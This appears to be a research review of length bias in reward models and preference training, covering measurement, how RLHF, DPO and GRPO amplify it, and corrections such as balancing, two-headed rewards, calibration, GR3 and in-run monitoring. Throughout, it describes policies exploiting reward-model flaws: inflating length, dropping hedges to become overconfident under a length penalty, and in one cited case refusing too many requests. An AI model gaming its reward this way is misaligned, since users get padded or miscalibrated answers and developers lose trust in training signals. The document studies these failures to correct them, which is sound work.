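Suppose two answers to a question are equally correct, clear and complete, but one has 200 tokens and the other 500. If a reward model scores the longer one 0.06 higher, that difference is its length bias on this pair. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a reward model's sensitivity to any attribute of a text in this way, as an average over many prompts:

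effect = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)].

For length, x is the prompt, y₁ is the longer version of an answer, and y₀ is a shorter version that is otherwise identical.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset doesn't measure the effect of length, because the long answers may also contain more facts or fewer typing errors. Asking a language model to lengthen each answer is better, but the rewriter tends to change other things too, such as grammar and tone. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice. For length, they would lengthen a short answer, shorten the result, and compare the two rewrites, so that both contain the rewriter's side effects. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and change the score by an amount that doesn't depend on length. The first condition is hard to meet, because a rewriter often adds content when it lengthens a text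 and removes content when it shortens one.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias without any rewriting, as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% has a bias of 20 percentage points. However, the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

### A slope instead of an offset

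*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt makes no difference, even if the constant differs between prompts, because the policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

If the score instead contains a term bT, where T is the number of tokens and b is the slope, the policy has the same incentive as an agent that receives an undiscounted offset of b at every step. Human comparisons determine b because the answers to a prompt usually differ in length. But as with segments of unequal length, the fitted b includes any preference for length that the judges had.

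### How training amplifies a small slope

With the drift penalty weighted by β, the best policy for RLHF training is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so small differences in score can cause large differences in probability.

If β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used to train a small Llama model, and the reward model has a slope of 0.02 per 100 tokens, an equally good answer that is 300 tokens longer scores 0.06 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would pick the longer answer 51.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from indifference. But the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by exp(0.06/0.02) = exp(3), or about 20.

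The effect on average length follows from the same formula. If the reference model's lengths have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to length, the new distribution is proportional to

exp(−(T − μ)²/(2σ²) + kT), with k = slope/β.

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ and a mean of μ + kσ². With k = 0.01 per token and σ = 200 tokens, the mean rises by 0.01 × 200² = 400 tokens, for example from 500 to 900.

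| β | Change in relative likelihood of an equally good answer 300 tokens longer | Rise in mean length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 20 times | 400 tokens |
| 0.05 | 3.3 times | 160 tokens |
| 0.1 | 1.8 times | 80 tokens |

These figures describe the optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. A real slope may also flatten for very long answers, and developers cap the number of tokens. Training amplifies differences in quality in the same way, so length matters most when the policy can lengthen answers more easily than improve them.

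### What early RLHF models learned

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this mechanism from the data to the finished policy. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, ranked by user votes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the preferred one came from a prompt that asked for a more helpful reply. They then trained each policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

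| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
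| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The study sorted answers by length into 20-token groups and compared rewards before and after training within each group, to find how much of the gain was not due to length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, or about 2% of the gain. This figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same group. A stronger drift penalty kept answer lengths before and after training closer together, and the share was still only 15%. The share was higher on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

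For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with 1 − |T/L − 1|, where L is a target length. This reward depends only on an answer's length, yet the resulting policies won about as often as those trained on human or synthetic preferences. The judges were prompted language models, which may favour length, but that cannot fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write longer answers by being more descriptive.

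The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. To explain the gap, the researchers tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair. It was unsure about most of them. Where it was confident, it mostly ranked the longer answer higher, including in most of its confident mistakes. Length was probably easier to learn than the other differences between answers. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after the researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so an imbalance in the data is not the only cause.

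### Newer reward models can penalise length

Later developers selected their training data to avoid a preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this had worked by comparing an older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, with four newer ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench2, a widely used benchmark.

The researchers used school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be short or long. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, then selected one correct and one incorrect solution. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, with the same final answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution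 above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
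| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was much longer. The newer models favored shorter solutions instead. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, preferred an incorrect solution to a verbose correct one in almost 44% of cases, compared with 19% when the correct solution was concise. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove a preference for length can produce a preference for brevity strong enough to override correctness.

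Reber and colleagues' work reveals a weakness in the test. Only the verbose solutions went through a rewriter, so the newer models may have penalised something other than length, such as a change in style or an error the rewriter introduced. Rewriting these solutions a second time, back to their original length, would help separate such effects from the effect of length.

On RewardBench2, which contains more varied prompts, all four newer models still gave higher scores to longer answers on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is consistent with the mathematics test, because good answers in RewardBench2 may tend to be longer, or length may affect scores differently in mathematics solutions and conversations. In either case, a developer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that these models need a length penalty, which would worsen their performance on verbose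 correct solutions.

### Removing the length direction from a reward model

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and computes the score from the last layer's activations at the final token. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates verbose from concise answers. For any new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

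h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The model's last step then computes the score from h′ instead of h. If the model represents verbosity mainly along p, the score can no longer depend much on verbosity.

For three of the four newer models, the repair brought accuracy on verbose solutions close to accuracy on concise ones, as the table shows. The small improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one percentage point in all four. DeBERTa fell to slightly below chance in both versions, which suggests that its earlier success with verbose solutions came entirely from their length.

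On RewardBench2, the repair reduced DeBERTa's rank correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy barely changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The newer models' correlations with length rose slightly, as one would expect from removing a length penalty.

The researchers also tested *best-of-N selection*, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of many answers to one prompt. With 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the repair reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. It also raised the share of selected answers that were correct from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of DeBERTa. For open-ended prompts, the researchers had to compute a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts. According to a judge whose verdicts were statistically adjusted for length, four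 of the five repaired models then selected better answers than the originals, but AllenAI-Llama-8B selected worse ones.

A separate test shows why a single direction is often enough. Using the newer models' activations, a simple classifier could tell verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly. After the researchers removed the direction it relied on, a new classifier scored 0.51 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it still scored 0.77, so that model represents length along several directions.

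### When length is part of quality

A longer answer is often better because it contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split quality into *desirability*, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and *information mass*, the amount of information in an answer. They argue that length affects judgements mainly through information mass.

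In one study, GPT-4 compared its own ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost more than half of their comparisons with the originals. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers to a prompt that asked for thorough coverage beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Ten reward models produced the same ranking, with average scores of 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

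Hu and colleagues present the reward model scores as evidence of length bias, but the detailed answers also contained more information, so quality varied too. Human judges also preferred the detailed answers to ordinary ones in 62% of comparisons and the concise answers to ordinary ones in only 11%, so at least some of the difference in score reflects what people wanted. When the researchers compared the same answers with alternatives of similar length, the concise ones won 30% of human comparisons and the detailed ones 56%. Length or the information that comes with it therefore accounted for much of the original gap.

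*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effects of filler and content by testing five language models as judges on answers with added filler and on answers with missing parts. All five chose the complete answer over the truncated one in at least 88% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler, while the other three tended to prefer the answer with added filler. A judge that rewards complete answers can therefore still have length bias, which a test with only truncated answers would miss.

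*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* found that models judging answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on data where the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of comparisons. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

Whether length is a confounder depends on what researchers hold fixed when they compare answers. If they fix only correctness, rewarding a longer answer for a useful explanation counts as length bias. If they also fix the information in the answer, only rewarding extra words counts. Fein and colleagues use a narrower standard for mathematics, which is that length alone should not lead a reward model to prefer an incorrect solution. By that standard, a reward model may score a concise correct solution above a verbose correct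 one, as many users would, as long as both score above the incorrect solution. Researchers have no equally clear way to hold quality fixed for essays or medical advice, where correctness is harder to check.

### Summed log-ratios in direct preference optimisation

A policy can also learn to write longer answers because of the training method. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

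R(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO then trains the policy so that its log-ratios predict people's choices.

As in the drift penalty, each log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. With β = 0.1 and an average term of 0.01, an answer of 300 tokens has an implicit reward of 0.3 and one of 100 tokens has 0.1, even though the average per token is the same. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO therefore overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when that answer is shorter. It also argues that long preferred answers have more influence on training, which leads to wordiness. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*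 (2024) also derives a strong link between the implicit reward and the length of the training answers.

DPO gives a pair less weight as the preferred answer's lead in reward grows, so overestimating that answer's reward by itself reduces the pair's influence. But the update for each answer sums one term per token, so longer answers tend to produce larger updates at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model and every pair has the same weight. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO would still arrive at the reward that best fits the comparisons, whatever the answers' lengths. The summing therefore distorts how training proceeds, and it adds to any preference for length in the data.

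Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO exploited length heavily in summarisation and dialogue. They link this to the policy's use of answers unlike those in its training data. Hu and colleagues measured how much longer answers contribute to apparent quality, using three sizes of TÜLU 2, an openly available language model. DPO increased average answer length from 184–204 words to 267–283 words. It also raised the win rate against GPT-4 by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the small, medium and large models. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement remained. These results do not separate the effects of the summing and the comparisons used in training.

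### Dividing by length in GRPO

Reasoning models often write longer answers as their training progresses, even when a program rather than a reward model checks their answers. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the models were learning to reason more carefully. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) traced part of the growth to the loss function of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm associated with DeepSeek's reasoning models.

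GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the incorrect ones −1. The algorithm then divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so the weight on each token is

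advantage / answer length.

An incorrect answer of 100 tokens thus gets a weight of −0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.001, so training discourages the longer answer less. Correct answers get the same weights with a positive sign, so training reinforces the shorter answer more. The policy therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones.

The overall effect on length depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that the model gets more hard training questions wrong, which pushes length up until it can solve most of them. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that training favours shorter answers if it uses only correct ones and longer answers if it uses only incorrect ones.

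Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO. They compared this corrected version with standard GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, using mathematics questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both versions as the reward rose, so some of the growth accompanied real improvement. But with standard GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. The corrected version prevented this, and its incorrect answers on test questions were substantially shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance.

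They found the same division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of language model training, where it is harmless because every text block has the same length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) has since found the predicted pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose incorrect answers tend to be much longer than its correct ones when the loss is averaged over each answer separately, as in GRPO.

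Removing the division may not make a model more accurate. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that Liu and colleagues' version did not clearly improve the performance of agents that search for information. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' own results, since the main benefit they reported was shorter answers at similar accuracy. Several later algorithms have nevertheless dropped the division, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight per unit of advantage, regardless of the length of its answer.

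## Corrections for length bias and their side effects

Changing GRPO's loss removes one cause of long answers, but a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores will still encourage them. Developers have tried to correct this bias by changing the comparison data, the reward model, its scores or the policy training. Most of these corrections shorten answers. Showing that the shorter answers are as good is harder, because longer answers often contain more useful content or more expressions of doubt.

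### Balancing the comparisons

If the longer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, a reward model can be right 60% of the time by looking only at length. Developers can remove this shortcut by training on a sample in which longer and shorter answers win about equally often. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, did this for small reward models that choose training data for DPO. If f₊ is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is at least as long as the other, and f₋ is the share of the remaining pairs, they draw the first group with a share of

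exp(f₊/τ) / [exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ)].

The constant τ sets the strength of the balancing. With shares of 60% and 40%, τ = 1 reduces the larger share to 55%, and τ = 2 reduces it to 52.5%. A small τ increases the imbalance, and τ = 0.2 would raise the larger share to 73%.

They also put a length term into the reward model's loss, which becomes

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − ρ × difference in length),

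where σ is the logistic function, and they subtract the same term from the reward model's score differences afterwards. A flexible enough reward model could cancel this term by adding ρ per unit of length to its own scores, and the final differences would then be the same as without the correction. The term therefore helps only if training stops short of that point. Data selection worked less well when Zhang and colleagues removed both the balancing and the length term, but that test does not separate their effects.

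Balancing can also remove information about quality. Singhal and colleagues tried it on three datasets, and Lamparth and colleagues collect the results with those of other earlier corrections. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points although the correlation hardly changed, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary one. On Stack, the policy trained with balancing won 57%.

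### Separate heads for length and quality

A reward model's last layer normally produces one number. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave it two outputs, or heads, a quality score Q and a length score L. The sum Q + L has to predict people's choices, so the model can still use length to explain the data. A second loss term separates the two scores:

|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length.

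The training program computes the correlations of L and Q with answer length over each batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when L correlates perfectly with length and Q is uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard L and train the policy on Q.

This reduced the quality score's correlation with length almost to zero. At the same answer length, policies trained on the quality score also scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, under both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax.

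However, Q can be uncorrelated with length only if it leaves out any real tendency for longer answers to be better. If answers in the data improve with length because they contain more useful detail, the loss assigns that improvement to L, which developers discard.

Lamparth and colleagues report that two later groups got worse results from their own versions of the method. In one version, the corrected policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, and its answers were 206 tokens long, compared with 261 for the uncorrected policy. In the other, the corrected policy did worse than the model it started from, so that implementation may have been faulty.

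### When people want a long answer

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu and colleagues, 2025) deals with overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues report that Bu's group tested data balancing and the two-headed model on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer. Each correction more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts and lowered its overall accuracy. A policy trained after balancing wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 for the starting model, and won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%.

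Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length score and adds it back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so length can count for more in a request for a detailed explanation than in a request for a date. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, and its answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). These figures come from a single training run, so the evidence for this method is weaker than the evidence against uniform corrections, which fail on long-answer prompts.

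### Subtracting the effect of length from the scores

Developers can also correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the scores of many answers and subtract it:

corrected difference = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(length of x₁) − r̂(length of x₂)].

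Here r̂ is the typical score at a given length. Locally weighted regression estimates it by fitting a line around each length, with more weight on answers of similar length, and then refitting with less weight on outliers. Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.4, but the typical scores at those lengths are 1.7 and 0.9. The corrected difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

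The method takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers. It raised the scores of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a test that uses fixed pairs of answers, by about 3 points on average. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose the training pairs for DPO, which improved the resulting policies' length-adjusted win rates.

The method's weak point is its assumption that answers of any two lengths have the same true quality on average. If longer answers are better on average, the method removes that difference as if it were bias.

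The method also causes a problem when a policy uses the corrected scores, because it estimates one curve for all prompts, while the policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Suppose essay requests get long answers with high scores, and factual questions get short answers with lower ones. Score and length are then correlated across the dataset, even if length makes no difference to the score within any prompt. Subtracting the overall curve would penalize longer answers within each prompt.

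Lamparth and colleagues tested this on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. They used best-of-N selection with 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model, on prompts from AlpacaEval (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The correction reduced the average size of the overall correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlations within prompts did not follow the same pattern.

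| Reward model | AlpacaEval, correlation within prompts | GSM8K, correlation within prompts | GSM8K, correct answers selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
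| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The correction worked well for the old DeBERTa model, which had the strongest bias. For the four newer models, it left a preference for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and created or enlarged a preference for longer ones on GSM8K. The effect on the selected answers was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, a length-adjusted judge preferred the corrected models' selections 48.2% to 51.2% of the time. The clearest harm was to AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 3.6 percentage points on mathematics. Fein and colleagues' repair of the activations did better on average in the same test, but it also worsened AllenAI-Llama-8B's AlpacaEval selections.

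### Subtracting a penalty for each token

The most direct correction during policy training is to replace the reward R with

R − αT,

where T is the number of tokens and α is a constant. If the reward model adds b per token regardless of quality, setting α = b cancels the bias exactly. But b is unknown, and Chen and colleagues point out that the relationship between reward and length keeps changing as the policy's answers change. They tried several values of α and found that a penalty improved the balance between score and length, though less than their two-headed reward model did.

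Park and colleagues added a similar penalty to the DPO loss. Lamparth and colleagues report that it made answers shorter, but that the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% in one summarisation setting. With the penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the policy's implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

A subtracted penalty has another weakness in GRPO, which divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, each with a reward of 0. Without a penalty, the policy learns nothing from them. Any penalty, however small, gives them advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 because the division scales the differences back up, so the policy learns to give short wrong answers.

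### Rescaling rewards within a group

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this by multiplying instead of subtracting. Their method, GR3, gives an answer of length ℓ the reward

R × 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the answers in its group. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, so it gains nothing by being short. Since the penalty depends on the group's average, a hard problem that requires long answers does not automatically incur a larger one.

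With α = 0.33, the value they chose, the factor is 0.75 for an answer of average length and 0.60 for one twice as long, so the longer answer needs a reward about 25% higher to score higher after scaling. To choose α, they ran a short trial and took the largest value at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost never received a negative advantage. Setting α to 1.0 shortened answers much more, but performance improved little.

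Multiplication works only if rewards are not negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by the smaller factor given to longer answers moves it up toward zero, which would favour those answers. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues converted each reward model score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the score of a reference answer. They did this to make training more stable, but it also keeps the rewards nonnegative.

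Researchers trained two Qwen3 chat models with the same reward model and tested them on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
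| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. GR3 reached 92.8 with almost no change in length. Most of GR3's improvement therefore came from training on the reward model, and at least half of the length that GRPO added was unnecessary for the score.

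GR3 also works when a program checks the answers. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 60.1% with 7,923 tokens after GR3, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after GRPO. On a coding test, the GR3 model scored slightly lower than the GRPO model (41.6 against 42.4) but used about a third fewer tokens. These are strong efficiency results, but an overall chat score may not show changes in particular qualities, such as how confident the answers sound.

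### Watching length during the run

A policy can exploit a weakness in the reward model that tests before training did not reveal. The Chinese company MiniMax had this problem with MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model it released in 2025. For tasks without checkable answers, another language model judged whether each output was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer. This judge favoured longer outputs regardless of how well they reasoned. MiniMax varied the lengths and sources of the judge's training data, added examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changed its architecture. These measures and the checks before training often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

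The company therefore monitored length throughout the run. If outputs got longer and earned more reward without better task success or deeper reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also limited extreme reward values so that a single flaw in the judge would have less influence.

Monitoring is useful because it examines the answers the policy is learning to write, but it needs a measure of success that does not share the judge's bias. Such a measure is easier to find for mathematics than for essays. MiniMax reported no thresholds and no comparison with an unmonitored run, so its experience is stronger evidence that the earlier checks failed than that the monitoring worked.

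### Comparing policies at the same length

If the judge that evaluates a policy also likes long answers, a correction can look harmful merely because it shortened them. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training many policies with different settings and plotting each one's score against its average answer length. The score was

50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons,

measured against the starting model. They then compared the best scores that each method achieved at each length. This is informative but expensive, because every method needs many training runs.

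A less demanding correction is the *length-controlled win rate*, which uses a statistical adjustment to estimate how often a policy would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois and colleagues introduced it for AlpacaEval in 2024, and policies that had ranked higher because they were wordy lost much of their advantage. The adjustment is incomplete, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model was told to write at different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29%.

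Both methods adjust only for length. If a correction makes answers shorter and also more confident, a judge that favors confident answers may score the change as an improvement.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues found a case in which a length penalty did serious harm that some standard measures missed. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model supplied the reward R, from which they subtracted

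λ × tokens/100.

They ran four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open factual questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated how confident it was in its answer.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
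| Correct on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence departs from the share of correct answers. With λ = 8, it rose sharply, and the policy's confidence became less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused neither change. The penalty had no clear effect on *sycophancy*, measured as how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

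The proposed explanation is that reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, and hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping qualifications. Lamparth and colleagues call this general pattern *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether their reward model rewarded confidence in these runs, or whether the penalised policies refused more questions. The size of the harm is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%.

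The experiment also differs from a typical case of length bias because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left the policy without a penalty little room to become wordy. The strongest penalty pushed answers below their original length. At λ = 4, where the length stayed close to the original, the changes were at best borderline statistically significant. The result is a clear reason not to penalise answers that were not inflated, but it is weaker evidence about a moderate penalty on a policy whose answers have doubled in length.

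An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues describe, suggests the same. A policy trained with a fixed length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too many requests. The comparison did not include refusals by an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused the excess refusals.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell whether the bias has moved

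Researchers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after applying it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the learned reward is length + confidence + quality. The correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality. Suppose developers use this corrected reward to train four different starting models. The test set, the two learned rewards and the true reward are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them must also be the same.

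The outcomes can still differ, because the starting models write differently. Length may correlate with padding in one model's answers and with useful detail in another's. Training on a reward that includes length also increases whatever correlates with length, so removing length from the reward removes that increase. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and β = 1, the correction subtracts each feature's correlation with length from that feature's average.

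| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but the policy has also become more confident |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moved to confidence |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful detail removed |

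More test questions, or a separate set of questions about confidence, would not help unless the answers come from the trained policies. Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the policy behaves as though developers had doubled the weight β of the drift penalty.

The one exception is when the test answers come from the starting model itself and β is known. Researchers can then reweight the answers by exp(R/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the starting model rarely produces.

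The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with PPO results. A fixed test is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but it can't establish that a correction works.

To tell the four cases apart, researchers have to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, or select answers with each, and compare the results. They need to measure the change in true quality, to see whether the correction helped, and the change in every other feature the policy might exploit, to see whether the policy has shifted to another bias. They can rule out a shift only for the features they measured.

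### What thirty published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning, most of them concerned with length. None of the methods had enough reported results to show that it removed a bias rather than shifting it elsewhere.

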